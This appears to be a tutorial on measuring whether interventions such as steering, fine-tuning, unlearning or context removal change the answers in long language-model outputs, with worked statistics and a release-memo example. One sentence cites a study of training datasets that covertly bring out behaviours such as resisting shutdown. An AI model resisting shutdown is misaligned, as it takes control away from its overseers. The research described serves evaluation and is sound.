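# How to detect small changes that alter the answer in long language model outputs

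## Why a few tokens can change a long answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by adding one small piece at a time. Developers and researchers often make a deliberate change to a model or its input, called an *intervention*, and then need to find out how it affected the responses. They give the model the same request without the intervention (the *baseline condition*) and with it (the *intervention condition*), then compare the responses.

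Responses of several hundred words are harder to compare than one-word responses because the *answer*, the part a reader would act on, may take up very little of the text. The answer may be a recommendation, a value, a verdict or a refusal. An intervention can reverse it while leaving nearly all the other text unchanged, or reword the whole response without changing the answer. The amount of changed text is therefore a poor guide, and the task requires a *detector*, a procedure that takes two responses, or two sets of responses, and reports whether the answer changed.

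### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

The pieces that a model writes are *tokens*. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. At every step the model gives each token on the list a score for how well it would continue the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

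exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole list and T is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support system with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token, and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising the temperature moves probability towards the low-scoring options.

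| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A decoding method then picks a token. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable one, and people usually request it by setting the temperature to zero. (Software treats zero as a special case to avoid dividing by it.) *Sampling* picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy example, the model always looks up the order under greedy decoding, while under sampling at temperature 1 it escalates the case about one time in five.

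A language model adds each token it chooses to the text and uses the longer text to score the next one, so a small difference can affect what follows. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few characters but return different records. Sometimes the rest of the response changes completely after such a token, because the later sentences follow from it. If the token comes late or the remaining text fits both versions, hardly anything else may change, which makes the difference harder to measure.

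### Why two runs of one prompt differ

Sampling is the obvious reason the same prompt can produce different answers. Greedy decoding should remove this variation, but in practice some remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

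The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the server's additions, so the last digits of the token scores change with traffic. When two tokens nearly tie, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains, that is enough to change which one scores higher. When the engineers at Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on token probabilities was negligible close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is less certain.

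The Feynman difference is harmless because Queens is part of New York City, and no reader would act differently on the two versions. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes worse cases in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In these models, rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. Either way, a difference between the two conditions means little without the *repeat floor*, the rate of change when a researcher reruns the baseline condition.

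### Four kinds of intervention

Steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations, the intermediate values from which it computes its next-token scores. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as h ← h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the difference between the model's average activations on two opposing kinds of response, and α sets the strength. The model's weights, its learned parameters, do not change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores separately whether the intended behaviour appeared and what else changed. Steering usually does change other things. Adarsh and colleagues compared steered and unsteered text on 15 properties, including formality and the use of evidence, and found significant shifts in 424 of 495 tests. A detector for steered text therefore has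 to handle a lot of rewording that may have nothing to do with the answer.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. People usually check whether the model improved at the task in those examples, but it is harder to tell how its other answers changed. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but bring out an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, in models trained on them. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 datasets predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, so reading the training data can't replace comparing the model's responses before and after fine-tuning.

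*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes the aim of unlearning as a model that behaves "as if that data were never seen". Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this exactly, but it is too expensive for modern models, so practical methods approximate it. Researchers then need to check whether the targeted answers are gone and whether the others remain. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) also ask whether the removed influence comes back later. Successful unlearning may remove only one name or figure from a paragraph that otherwise reads as before.

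Context removal tests whether part of a model's input, such as a document or the earlier part of a conversation, affects the answer. It removes that text and leaves the model unchanged. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took 180 conversations and had a model answer each final message with and without the turns before it. A *judge model*, a language model that researchers ask to compare or grade responses, then compared the two answers. In 44.7% of cases (95% interval 34% to 56%), it found a difference that could change what the user does. This percentage is weighted to match the collections the sample came from.

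Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that two models can agree on the first token and then differ in how they elaborate, hedge or justify. Turning every question into a yes-or-no question and comparing only the first token, a tempting shortcut for all four, would miss these differences. For example, a response might open with "Yes" in both conditions but in one of them add a requirement that nobody can meet.

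### The release memo

In a constructed example, somebody asks a model for a memo on whether a company should release version 4.2 of its software. Most of the 400-token memo is background on what is new, which tests ran, who is on call, and what the two open defects are (an export that sometimes times out, and a login page that occasionally signs people out). The recommendation comes at the end. The memo exists in three versions.

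> Original: Two defects remain open. Both are minor. The team should now release version 4.2.

> Reworded: We still have a couple of known bugs, neither of them serious, so our advice is to ship 4.2.

> Reversed: Two defects remain open. Both are major. The team should not release version 4.2.

The reworded memo rephrases all of the background but keeps the original recommendation. The reversed memo is identical to the original except that "major" replaces "minor" and "not" replaces "now". If each of those words is one token, 398 of the 400 tokens match. The other two make up a *decisive change*, a difference of a few tokens that alters the answer.

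Suppose that in the baseline condition "minor" scores 0.1 higher than "major" and no other word is likely. At temperature 1, their probabilities are then 52.5% and 47.5%. An intervention that raises the score of "major" by 0.2 relative to "minor" swaps these probabilities, so greedy decoding writes "major". Once "major" is in the text, "not" becomes the natural word a little further on, so the first change leads to the second. Elsewhere in the memo, the top token may score 5 higher than the next, which gives it a probability above 99%, and the same shift doesn't change which token is chosen.

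The pattern also occurs outside invented memos. The benchmark in *MOLDCAST* (2026) uses real Wikipedia revisions in which an edit to a sentence changes whether it supports or refutes a claim, while leaving the sentence nearly identical. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, gives a linguistic reason to expect this. People reverse an instruction by inserting or swapping a word ("withhold the study drug" becomes "administer the study drug"), but they restate one faithfully by replacing most of its words. Frias measured overlap as the number of distinct tokens that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Naturally written reversals scored about 0.72 against their originals, and faithful full rewrites scored about 0.06.

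A method must therefore report the reversed memo as different from the original, but not the reworded one. Counting changed words gets both wrong, because there are two differences in the reversed memo and hundreds in the reworded one. The same problem occurs in single sentences. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that, with "The cat sat on a mat" as the reference, word-based measures typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug".

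### Sensitivity and false alarms

A single memo can show that a detector is bad, but measuring how good it is takes many pairs of responses. *Sensitivity* is the share of real answer changes that the detector reports. The *false alarm rate* is the share of pairs with the same answer that it reports as changed. Calculating either one requires pairs where we already know whether the answer changed, for instance because human readers checked. Here are invented counts for 200 such pairs.

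| | Detector reports a change | Detector reports no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Same answer | 18 | 102 | 120 |

The sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 18 out of 120, or 15%. Both figures are needed to judge a detector, because one that always reports a change has 100% sensitivity but also a 100% false alarm rate. On pairs built like the release memo, a detector that counted changed words, with a threshold of fifty, would have 0% sensitivity and a 100% false alarm rate.

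The raw number of reported changes can also mislead. In the table, the detector reports 78 changes and the true number is 80, but the totals are close only by luck, because the 20 misses and 18 false alarms almost cancel. If the same detector were run on 200 pairs of which only 20 had really changed, it would catch about 15 of those and raise about 27 false alarms. It would then report a change in 21% of pairs, when the true rate is 10%. Small interventions are likely to produce few real changes among many pairs, as in this example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses the same bias in the verdicts of judge models, using sensitivity and *specificity*, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

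### The methods in outline

Some methods compare the two texts directly, by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) defines an *embedding* as a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, or a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. It gives one number for a whole memo, and changing two tokens may barely affect that number. Other methods ask a judge model whether the answer changed, or first break each response into *claims*, short self-contained statements such as "The team should release version 4.2", and compare those.

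The remaining methods need access to the model as well as its text. One approach keeps the baseline response fixed and computes how much less probable it becomes under the intervention. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a version that leaves one passage out of the context and subtracts the response's resulting log probability from its log probability with the full context. This is a form of *attribution*, which assigns a share of the output, or of its probability, to parts of the input or to single tokens. Another approach, resampling, restarts the model from points inside a response and collects many continuations to find *forking tokens*, which are tokens whose replacement substantially changes the distribution of final answers.

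## Deciding what counts as a changed answer

Two people can read the same pair of memos and disagree about whether the answer changed, because one counts an added condition as a new answer and the other treats it as a detail. If researchers settle such cases after seeing the outputs, they may unintentionally favour the result they hoped for.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, show how easily this happens with language models. They had models classify peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. The reviews predate public language models, so any sizeable share of "AI" labels was false. In 73.9% of cases, a combination that produced this false finding on one model did not produce it on the next model released, so the finding had come from the set-up. They propose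 writing down, before the outputs exist, what a valid output looks like, how to extract and normalise the answer, which quantity to compute, and what to do with invalid outputs (for example, rerun once and then drop).

### Starting from what the reader does

A definition is easier to apply if it names a reader and that reader's options. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) does this for rewritten consumer complaints. In its instructions to a judge model, the reader is a careful complaints handler who can take no action, offer money or offer some other remedy. A difference counts as material if it could reasonably lead that handler to another choice. That test suits a handler who weighs the facts. It is too broad for a long memo, where almost any changed fact might sway somebody. A narrower version works better for responses that give an answer of their own:

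> The answer has changed if a reader who followed each response would do, or believe, something different on the question asked.

The words "on the question asked" still need detailed rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides a good model in the codebook it uses to compare versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to tests and precautions. A change counts if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence, but rewording at the same strength does not. The codebook ranks verbs by strength, from "must" and "will" through "intend to" and "may" down to "recommend". Dropping an item from a list that follows "including" counts, because such a list fixes the scope, whereas a list after "such as" only illustrates. In one of the codebook's worked examples, a commitment that a safety case "will be updated" was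 weakened to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Three repeat codings by a language model agreed closely on which changes were material, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 to 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a blind recoding of the 249 disputed items, alpha was only 0.43. This suggests the rules were clear for most items but much less clear for the hard ones, and agreement between runs of a model doesn't show that a person would agree. Zhu's first draft of the rules left six questions open that came up only during the first pass through the data. Testing a draft on responses to requests outside the study would reveal such questions earlier.

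### A rule for each kind of answer

Different requests call for different kinds of answer, and one request may call for several.

| Kind of answer | It has changed if | Changed | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | the advised option differs, or only one response sets a condition to meet first | "Release" / "Release after the fix" | "Release" / "Our advice is to ship" |
| Factual bottom line | both statements cannot be true as answers to the question | "The database failed first" / "The network failed first" | "The database failed first" / "It began with a database fault" |
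| Number | the values differ by more than the tolerance, or lie on opposite sides of a limit that matters | 8,282 / 9,100 | 8,282 / 8,333 |
| Compliance with a constraint | one response meets the constraint and the other breaks it | 190 words / 260 words, with a limit of 200 | 180 words / 195 words |
| Refusal or request for clarification | one response answers and the other declines or asks a question first | "Yes" / "Which region do you mean?" | two refusals in different words |

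For factual answers, it helps to ignore everything that doesn't bear on the question. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the judge model for *SimpleQA Verified*, their benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, graded inconsistently when a correct answer came with extra information. They now tell it to grade only the part that directly answers the question.

They also set a tolerance for each number. Counts up to 50 and inherently exact values must match exactly. Quantities from 51 to about 10,000 may generally differ by 1%, and larger ones by 5%. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, instead bases its tolerances on how much results would vary between reasonable methods, such as 50 cells either way in a count of 1,374,915. Whether a difference matters also depends on how the number will be used. If a company blocks any release with an error rate above 5%, then 4.9% and 5.1%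 are different answers.

Both benchmarks compare a response with a known correct value. Comparing two responses is more complicated, because two values can each fall within tolerance of a third but not of each other. At a 1% tolerance, 100 matches 101 and 101 matches 102, but 100 does not match 102. With repeated runs, it is safer to compare every response with one fixed reference value, such as the median of the baseline responses. Vague numbers also need a rule. The grading instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) treat "more than 50k" as no attempt, since it neither confirms nor contradicts the expected value. Under that rule, moving from "120k" to "more than 50k" would be a change from a value to no value.

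Hedged answers are the hardest to classify. *Jagged Judges* (2026) defines a hedged response as one with opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. That definition suits studies of tone, but it could cover a memo that lists two open defects and then firmly recommends release. Under Haas and colleagues' rule, a response that offers several candidates must eventually settle on one as more likely, and that one is the answer. Otherwise the response counts as not attempted. This rule is better for detecting changed answers, and a separate label can record whether hedging increased. It also helps to distinguish refusals, clarifying questions and failures to commit, because a reader does something different after each.

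### First token, reasoning, final answer

Two responses can diverge at some token, differ in the substance of their reasoning, or reach different final answers. The reversed release memo differs from the original in all three ways: "major" replaces "minor", the defects become serious, and the recommendation flips. The reworded memo differs from the original almost from its first token, but its reasoning and recommendation are the same.

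Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, measured all three levels after suppressing a single word of the prompt. They used the small model Qwen-3.5-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model answers the question with greedy decoding.
2. The researchers delete each prompt word in turn and compute how far the average log probability of the original response moves.
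3. Starting with the most influential word, they ask the same model whether the response depends on it, and stop at the first word for which the model answers no.
4. They set to zero the stored vectors through which later tokens draw on that word, and the model answers again.

The study found a word to suppress in 92.1% of the questions. Across its models and benchmarks, the suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. The results for GSM8K cover only the questions with a suppressed word.

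| Level | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First differing word | a number, a logical word or an entity, as opposed to an ordinary word | 45.3% |
| Reasoning | a different intermediate quantity, operation or claim, according to an unnamed judge model | 29.4% |
| Final answer | a different final answer | 23.0% |

Changes in wording, reasoning and final answer don't always occur together. More than half of the first differences were ordinary words, and at least 6.4% of the responses (29.4% minus 23.0%) had changed reasoning but the same final answer. Treating every first difference in a number, logical word or entity as a changed answer would give roughly double the true rate and miss any changed answer whose first difference was an ordinary word.

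Whether an answer changed is also a separate question from whether it is correct. In 13.5% of the responses a wrong answer became right, in 4.6% a right answer became wrong, and in 4.9% one wrong answer replaced another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) likewise separates the rate of changed answers from the change in accuracy, where gains and losses can cancel.

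These percentages shouldn't be applied to other interventions. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose influential words, tested only one small model on one kind of problem at this level of detail, and reported no repeat floor for comparison. The reasoning figure is the least certain because it depends on how the judge model distinguished new steps from paraphrases.

### Extracting the answer by rule

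To compare final answers, an evaluator must first extract them. A fixed rule, such as "take the last number", takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but the choice of rule can affect the result more than the intervention does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) scored the same 1,319 GSM8K responses from Qwen3-8B with three rules. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number, 87.87% when it took the number after a set marker, and 54.59% when it searched more loosely for phrases and equals signs.

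The last-number rule did best there but worst in *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026), which tested LAMBDA, a data-analysis system built on language models, on 153 numerical tasks. A human reader found that 72 of LAMBDA's answers matched the reference. The last-number rule recognised only 26% of those matches. A rule that first located the passage sharing most keywords with the question recognised 86%, and a language model that read the whole output recognised 97%. None of the three accepted a wrong answer. The last-number rule probably did worse here because LAMBDA ends its replies with suggestions for next steps, which often contain numbers, whereas solutions to GSM8K problems tend to end with the answer.

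An intervention can appear to change an answer when it only changes the format. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one model scored 0.3% when its output had to match exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. If an intervention changed whether a model added text after its answer, an exact-match rule would count many unchanged answers as changed.

Length limits have a similar effect. Verma found that with a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses were cut off and accuracy was 51.55%. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the share cut off to 0.2% and increased accuracy to 93.18%. Unfinished responses should have their own category, because otherwise an intervention that only makes responses longer would seem to remove answers. Keeping only the opening of each response doesn't solve the problem. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B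 Language Model* (2026) points out that responses commit to an answer in the opening, while the questions and qualifications come later.

Rule-based extraction works well when the request fixes the form and place of the answer, such as a number on a marked last line, but someone should still check a sample from both conditions by hand. A person or a model usually has to read free-form recommendations to identify the answer.

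### Why a short answer may not stand for the long one

An alternative is to ask for a short answer, either in a follow-up message or as a separate question. Zheng and Hsu tried the follow-up, telling LAMBDA to reply with only a number. This raised the share of tasks with a gradable answer from 36% to 97%. But in 78 of the 94 tasks that became gradable this way, even the language model had found no answer in the earlier output, so the short answer could not be checked against it. Occasionally LAMBDA also recalculated in response to the follow-up and replaced a number it had already given. The follow-up is a reasonable fallback when the long response contains no clear answer, provided that the results record which answers came from it.

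A separate short question has a bigger problem, because it removes the text that would have led up to the answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked models for a final answer alone, and also forced one by writing its opening words and stopping the model within 16 tokens. On competition maths questions where the models ignored the request and answered at length, the long replies were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for step-by-step answers. Forbidding all working did not fully prevent long replies, which 29 models still gave about a third of the time on GSM8K. An intervention that changed how often a model writes out its working could therefore change the short answers without changing the long ones. Multiple-choice tests of steering carry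 much the same risk.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) compared short and long answers to factual questions. They wrote five questions on each of 600 topics and asked 16 models to answer them, once separately and once combined into a single long request. A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, marked each answer right or wrong, agreeing with a human on 92.0% of short and 94.8% of long responses. For nearly every model, the short and long answers received the same mark in 73% to 78% of cases.

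The true rate of matching answers is probably lower than 73% to 78%, because different answers can get the same mark, as when a model gives two different wrong dates. When the marks differ, the answers nearly always differ too, so few matching answers are missed. All the models were also wrong in both forms more often than they were right in both. If a model had the same mark on 75% of the questions, with 25% right both times and 50% wrong both times, only the answers to that 25% would be sure to match.

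Accuracy in the long responses also fell from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth. Better-known facts may have tended to come first, which could explain some of that drop. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models' short and long answers may agree more often. Anyone who wants to substitute short questions should first measure how often they produce the same answers as the long request in the baseline condition.

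### Right answer, wrong language

A definition of a changed answer can also fail by leaving out part of the request. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tests versions of an intervention meant to improve a model's maths in many languages. The intervention estimates the directions in which the model's activations differ between languages, weakens them in the middle layers and strengthens them near the output. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, with 250 problems in each of eleven languages, and scored every response on whether the number was correct and whether the response stayed in the language of the problem (*language fidelity*). *Joint accuracy* is the share of responses that pass both.

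| Version | Accuracy | Language fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Highest accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Highest joint accuracy | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

In the second row, accuracy rose by almost three points, but joint accuracy fell by 8.8 points. In that version, 11.93% of responses had the right number but failed the language test (65.75 minus 53.82), compared with 0.18% before. Those answers are useless to a pupil who asked in Thai and can't read English. Joint accuracy has to be calculated by scoring each response on both counts, because the two separate percentages don't show how often both failures occur in the same response.

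The researchers produced a similar trade-off without intervening on the activations. When they replaced the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones, accuracy in nine other languages rose by 3.42 points and fidelity fell by 95.45. The modest gain in both accuracy and fidelity in the last row is less certain, because they chose that version as the best of 37 on the same problems they used to test it.

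The scoring rules were specific enough for someone else to apply. The answer is the last number in the answer field, after conversion of local digits. The script or a language detector determines the language, and a response in no identifiable language fails. For other requests, the same method means listing each constraint that matters to the reader and recording it separately from the main answer, to show which changed.

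### A complete rule for the release memo

For the release memo, the reader is a manager who must decide today what to do with version 4.2. The only constraint in the request is that the memo be in English. The rule could read as follows.

> 1. Read the whole memo and record one verdict: release now; release after a stated condition; do not release; no commitment; refusal; or clarifying question.
> 2. If the memo favours one verdict overall, record that verdict. "On balance, we would release" means release now. If it gives conflicting verdicts and does not settle on one, record no commitment.
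> 3. A condition counts only if somebody must meet it before the release and the memo does not report it as met. Advice for after the release, such as watching the error logs, does not count.
> 4. Record the version number and any release date or share of users in the verdict. Versions and dates must match exactly. Shares of users may differ by up to 5 percentage points.
> 5. Record whether the memo is in English.
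> 6. The answer has changed if any entry under 1, 4 or 5 differs, or if both memos set conditions and a team could meet one memo's condition without meeting the other's.
> 7. Ignore wording, order, length and tone. Record changes in the facts or reasons separately, as changed reasoning.
> 8. If a memo stops at the token limit, rerun it once with twice the limit. If it is still incomplete, exclude the pair and report the number of exclusions for each experimental condition.

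Only the reversed memo changes the answer, because it gets "do not release" while the original and reworded memos both get "release now".

A memo that ends, "The team should release version 4.2 once the login defect is fixed," is a borderline case, since it still favours release and the condition could seem minor. Under the rule the answer has changed, because a manager who followed this version would wait instead of releasing today, as the original advised.

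The other is a memo in which only the first of the two decisive tokens changes: "Both are major. The team should now release version 4.2." A cautious manager might hesitate over it, and the difference would probably be material under the complaints handler's test. Under this rule, the answer is the same because the recommendation is still to release now. The new severity counts as changed reasoning.

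## Collecting outputs and allowing for chance

Even with a written rule for deciding each memo's verdict, one memo from each condition is weak evidence about the intervention. Suppose the model, without any intervention, recommends releasing version 4.2 in 80% of its memos and holding it back in the other 20%. Two baseline memos would disagree 32% of the time, so a disagreement between a steered memo and a baseline memo may have nothing to do with the steering.

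### Which runs to collect

To separate the effect of the intervention from chance, researchers can collect several sets of responses to the same prompts.

| Run | Intervention | Wording of the request | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | original | the usual answers |
| Repeat | no | original | the repeat floor |
| Paraphrase | no | harmlessly reworded | how easily wording alone changes the answer |
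| Intervention | yes | original | the answers under the intervention |
| Intervention on paraphrases | yes | harmlessly reworded | whether the effect holds across wordings |

Each run should contain several independent responses, or *draws*, per prompt. Measuring disagreement within a condition requires at least two. Baseline and intervention runs should also alternate in time. If the baseline runs on Monday and the intervention on Friday, and the provider updates the model in between, the comparison includes the effect of the update.

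The draws should use the temperature people will run the model at. Greedy decoding is a poor guide to how often an answer occurs. If the chance of "hold" rises from 20% to 35%, greedy decoding will probably produce "release" in both conditions, while a rise from 49% to 51% can look like a reversal. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, doesn't remove the need for repeats. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Most interventions alter the probabilities to which the random choices apply.

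### The same score with different answers

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj used exact repeats to find out how many changed answers a change of format really causes. They took 60 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of reasoning problems, and put each to 41 model versions in four forms:

- the original question;
- a relabelled version, in which the options stay in place but each label moves on by one;
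- a reordered version, in which the last option moves to the front and keeps its label;
- an exact repeat of the original.

They compared the content of the chosen options, so picking the same date under a new letter did not count as a change. For each question they scored 1 if the altered version changed the answer and 0 if it did not, then subtracted the score for the exact repeat, calculated the same way. The average of these differences is the *excess over repetition*. An excess of 8 percentage points means the alteration changed eight more answers per hundred questions than the exact repeat did.

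| Model versions | Excess from relabelling (95% interval) | Excess from reordering (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First 18, temperature zero | 6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | 8.2 (5.7 to 10.7) |
| Another 10, temperature zero | 11.8 (7.2 to 17.2) | 16.6 (11.8 to 21.4) |
| Another 13, no temperature specified | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.5) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.2) |

The three groups contain different models, so the last row doesn't show that leaving out the temperature makes answers stable.

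Accuracy would have missed much of this. On the 50 questions with an objectively correct answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 39 both before and after relabelling, yet 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. The exact repeat changed four answers, so the excess was 7 out of 50, or 14 points. Satla and Nagaraj picked this example after seeing the results, and it may not be typical. The arithmetic behind it is general:

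change in accuracy = share of answers gained − share of answers lost

A gain is a wrong answer that becomes right, and a loss is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of gains minus the share of losses, which for GPT-4o is 5/50 − 5/50 = 0. Across the ten versions in the second row of the table, reordering changed 113 of 500 answers (22.6%) to the objective questions, compared with 26 for the repeat. Reordering produced 48 gains and 33 losses, so accuracy rose by only 3 points.

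Even a plain repeat can hide changes in this way. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Of the seven verdicts that changed, four went in one direction and three in the other. The study applied McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. The test's *p-value* is the probability of an imbalance at least this large between the two directions if each changed verdict were a coin flip. Here it was 1, which is a sensible result for the overall rejection rate but is no evidence that the individual verdicts stayed the same.

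### How often two draws disagree

Subtracting the repeat floor seems an obvious way to isolate the effect of an intervention, but it has a flaw when answers vary from draw to draw. Let p be the chance of "hold" in the baseline condition and q its chance under the intervention, with "release" as the only other verdict. One draw from each condition will disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

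and two baseline draws will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If the intervention raises the chance of "hold" from p = 0.20 to q = 0.35, the first formula gives 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.41, and the second gives 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32. The excess is 9 points, although the chance of "hold" rose by 15. In general, the excess is

(p + q − 2pq) − (2p − 2p²) = (q − p) − 2p(q − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

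The factor 1 − 2p shrinks as p approaches 0.5. At p = 0.5 the excess is zero, because a response drawn from an evenly split baseline disagrees with any other response half the time, whatever q is. The excess is negative when the intervention makes the model's usual answer more common, because responses with the intervention then disagree with baseline responses less often than baseline responses disagree with each other.

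Drawing at least twice from the intervention condition as well solves the problem. Twice the cross-condition disagreement, minus the disagreement within each condition, is

2(p + q − 2pq) − 2p(1 − p) − 2q(1 − q) = 2(p − q)²

which is zero only if p and q are equal. In each row below, the chance of "hold" changes by 15 points.

| Chance of "hold" | Disagreement across conditions | Within baseline | Within intervention | Excess over repeat | 2(p − q)² |
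|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 41% | 32% | 45.5% | 9 points | 0.045 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 50% | 50% | 45.5% | 0 points | 0.045 |
| 0.20 to 0.05 | 23% | 32% | 9.5% | −9 points | 0.045 |

With more than two possible verdicts, the same calculation gives the sum of the squared differences in their probabilities. It is most useful with many prompts and a few draws for each, because changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If "hold" becomes 15 points more likely on half the prompts and 15 points less likely on the other half, the average change is zero but the average of 2(p − q)² is 0.045. Estimates from a few draws are noisy, though, and can fall below zero.

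The excess in *Labels, Sources and Routes* has this weakness in principle, but it probably matters little because at temperature zero most questions have a nearly certain answer and p is close to 0 or 1.

### How many draws

With enough draws for a single prompt, researchers can compare the two shares of "hold" directly. The number they need depends on the *power* they want, which is the chance that the test will detect a change of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, a common approximation is

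n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where n is the number of draws per condition, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 0.20 to 0.35, this gives 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 draws per condition. Detecting half that rise, from 0.20 to 0.275, takes about 500. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a similar calculation for 0.50 against 0.57, which required 796 observations per condition.

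Many studies use far fewer draws. With five per condition, a split of 0 "hold" verdicts in one condition and 3 in the other would not be significant in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The split would have to be 0 and 4. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, calculates that earlier studies with five repeats had a power of only about 15% to 23% to detect large effects within a single combination of model and question. In one of its datasets, reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 repeats. A non-significant result from five draws therefore gives almost no information about whether a change had an effect.

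If the question concerns a whole class of requests, the draws can be spread over many prompts. Wang splits the variation in a result into *data noise*, which comes from the choice of prompts, and *prediction noise*, which comes from different responses to the same prompt. For N prompts with K draws each, the variance of the average difference between two conditions is

(D + P/K) / N

where D and P are the variances due to data noise and prediction noise. Suppose D is 0.02 and P is 0.18. Going from one draw to nine reduces the numerator from 0.20 to 0.04, but no number of further draws can bring it below 0.02. For a fixed total number of responses, new prompts reduce the variance of the average more than extra draws do. Extra draws are still necessary for measuring the repeat floor and for finding out which prompts changed.

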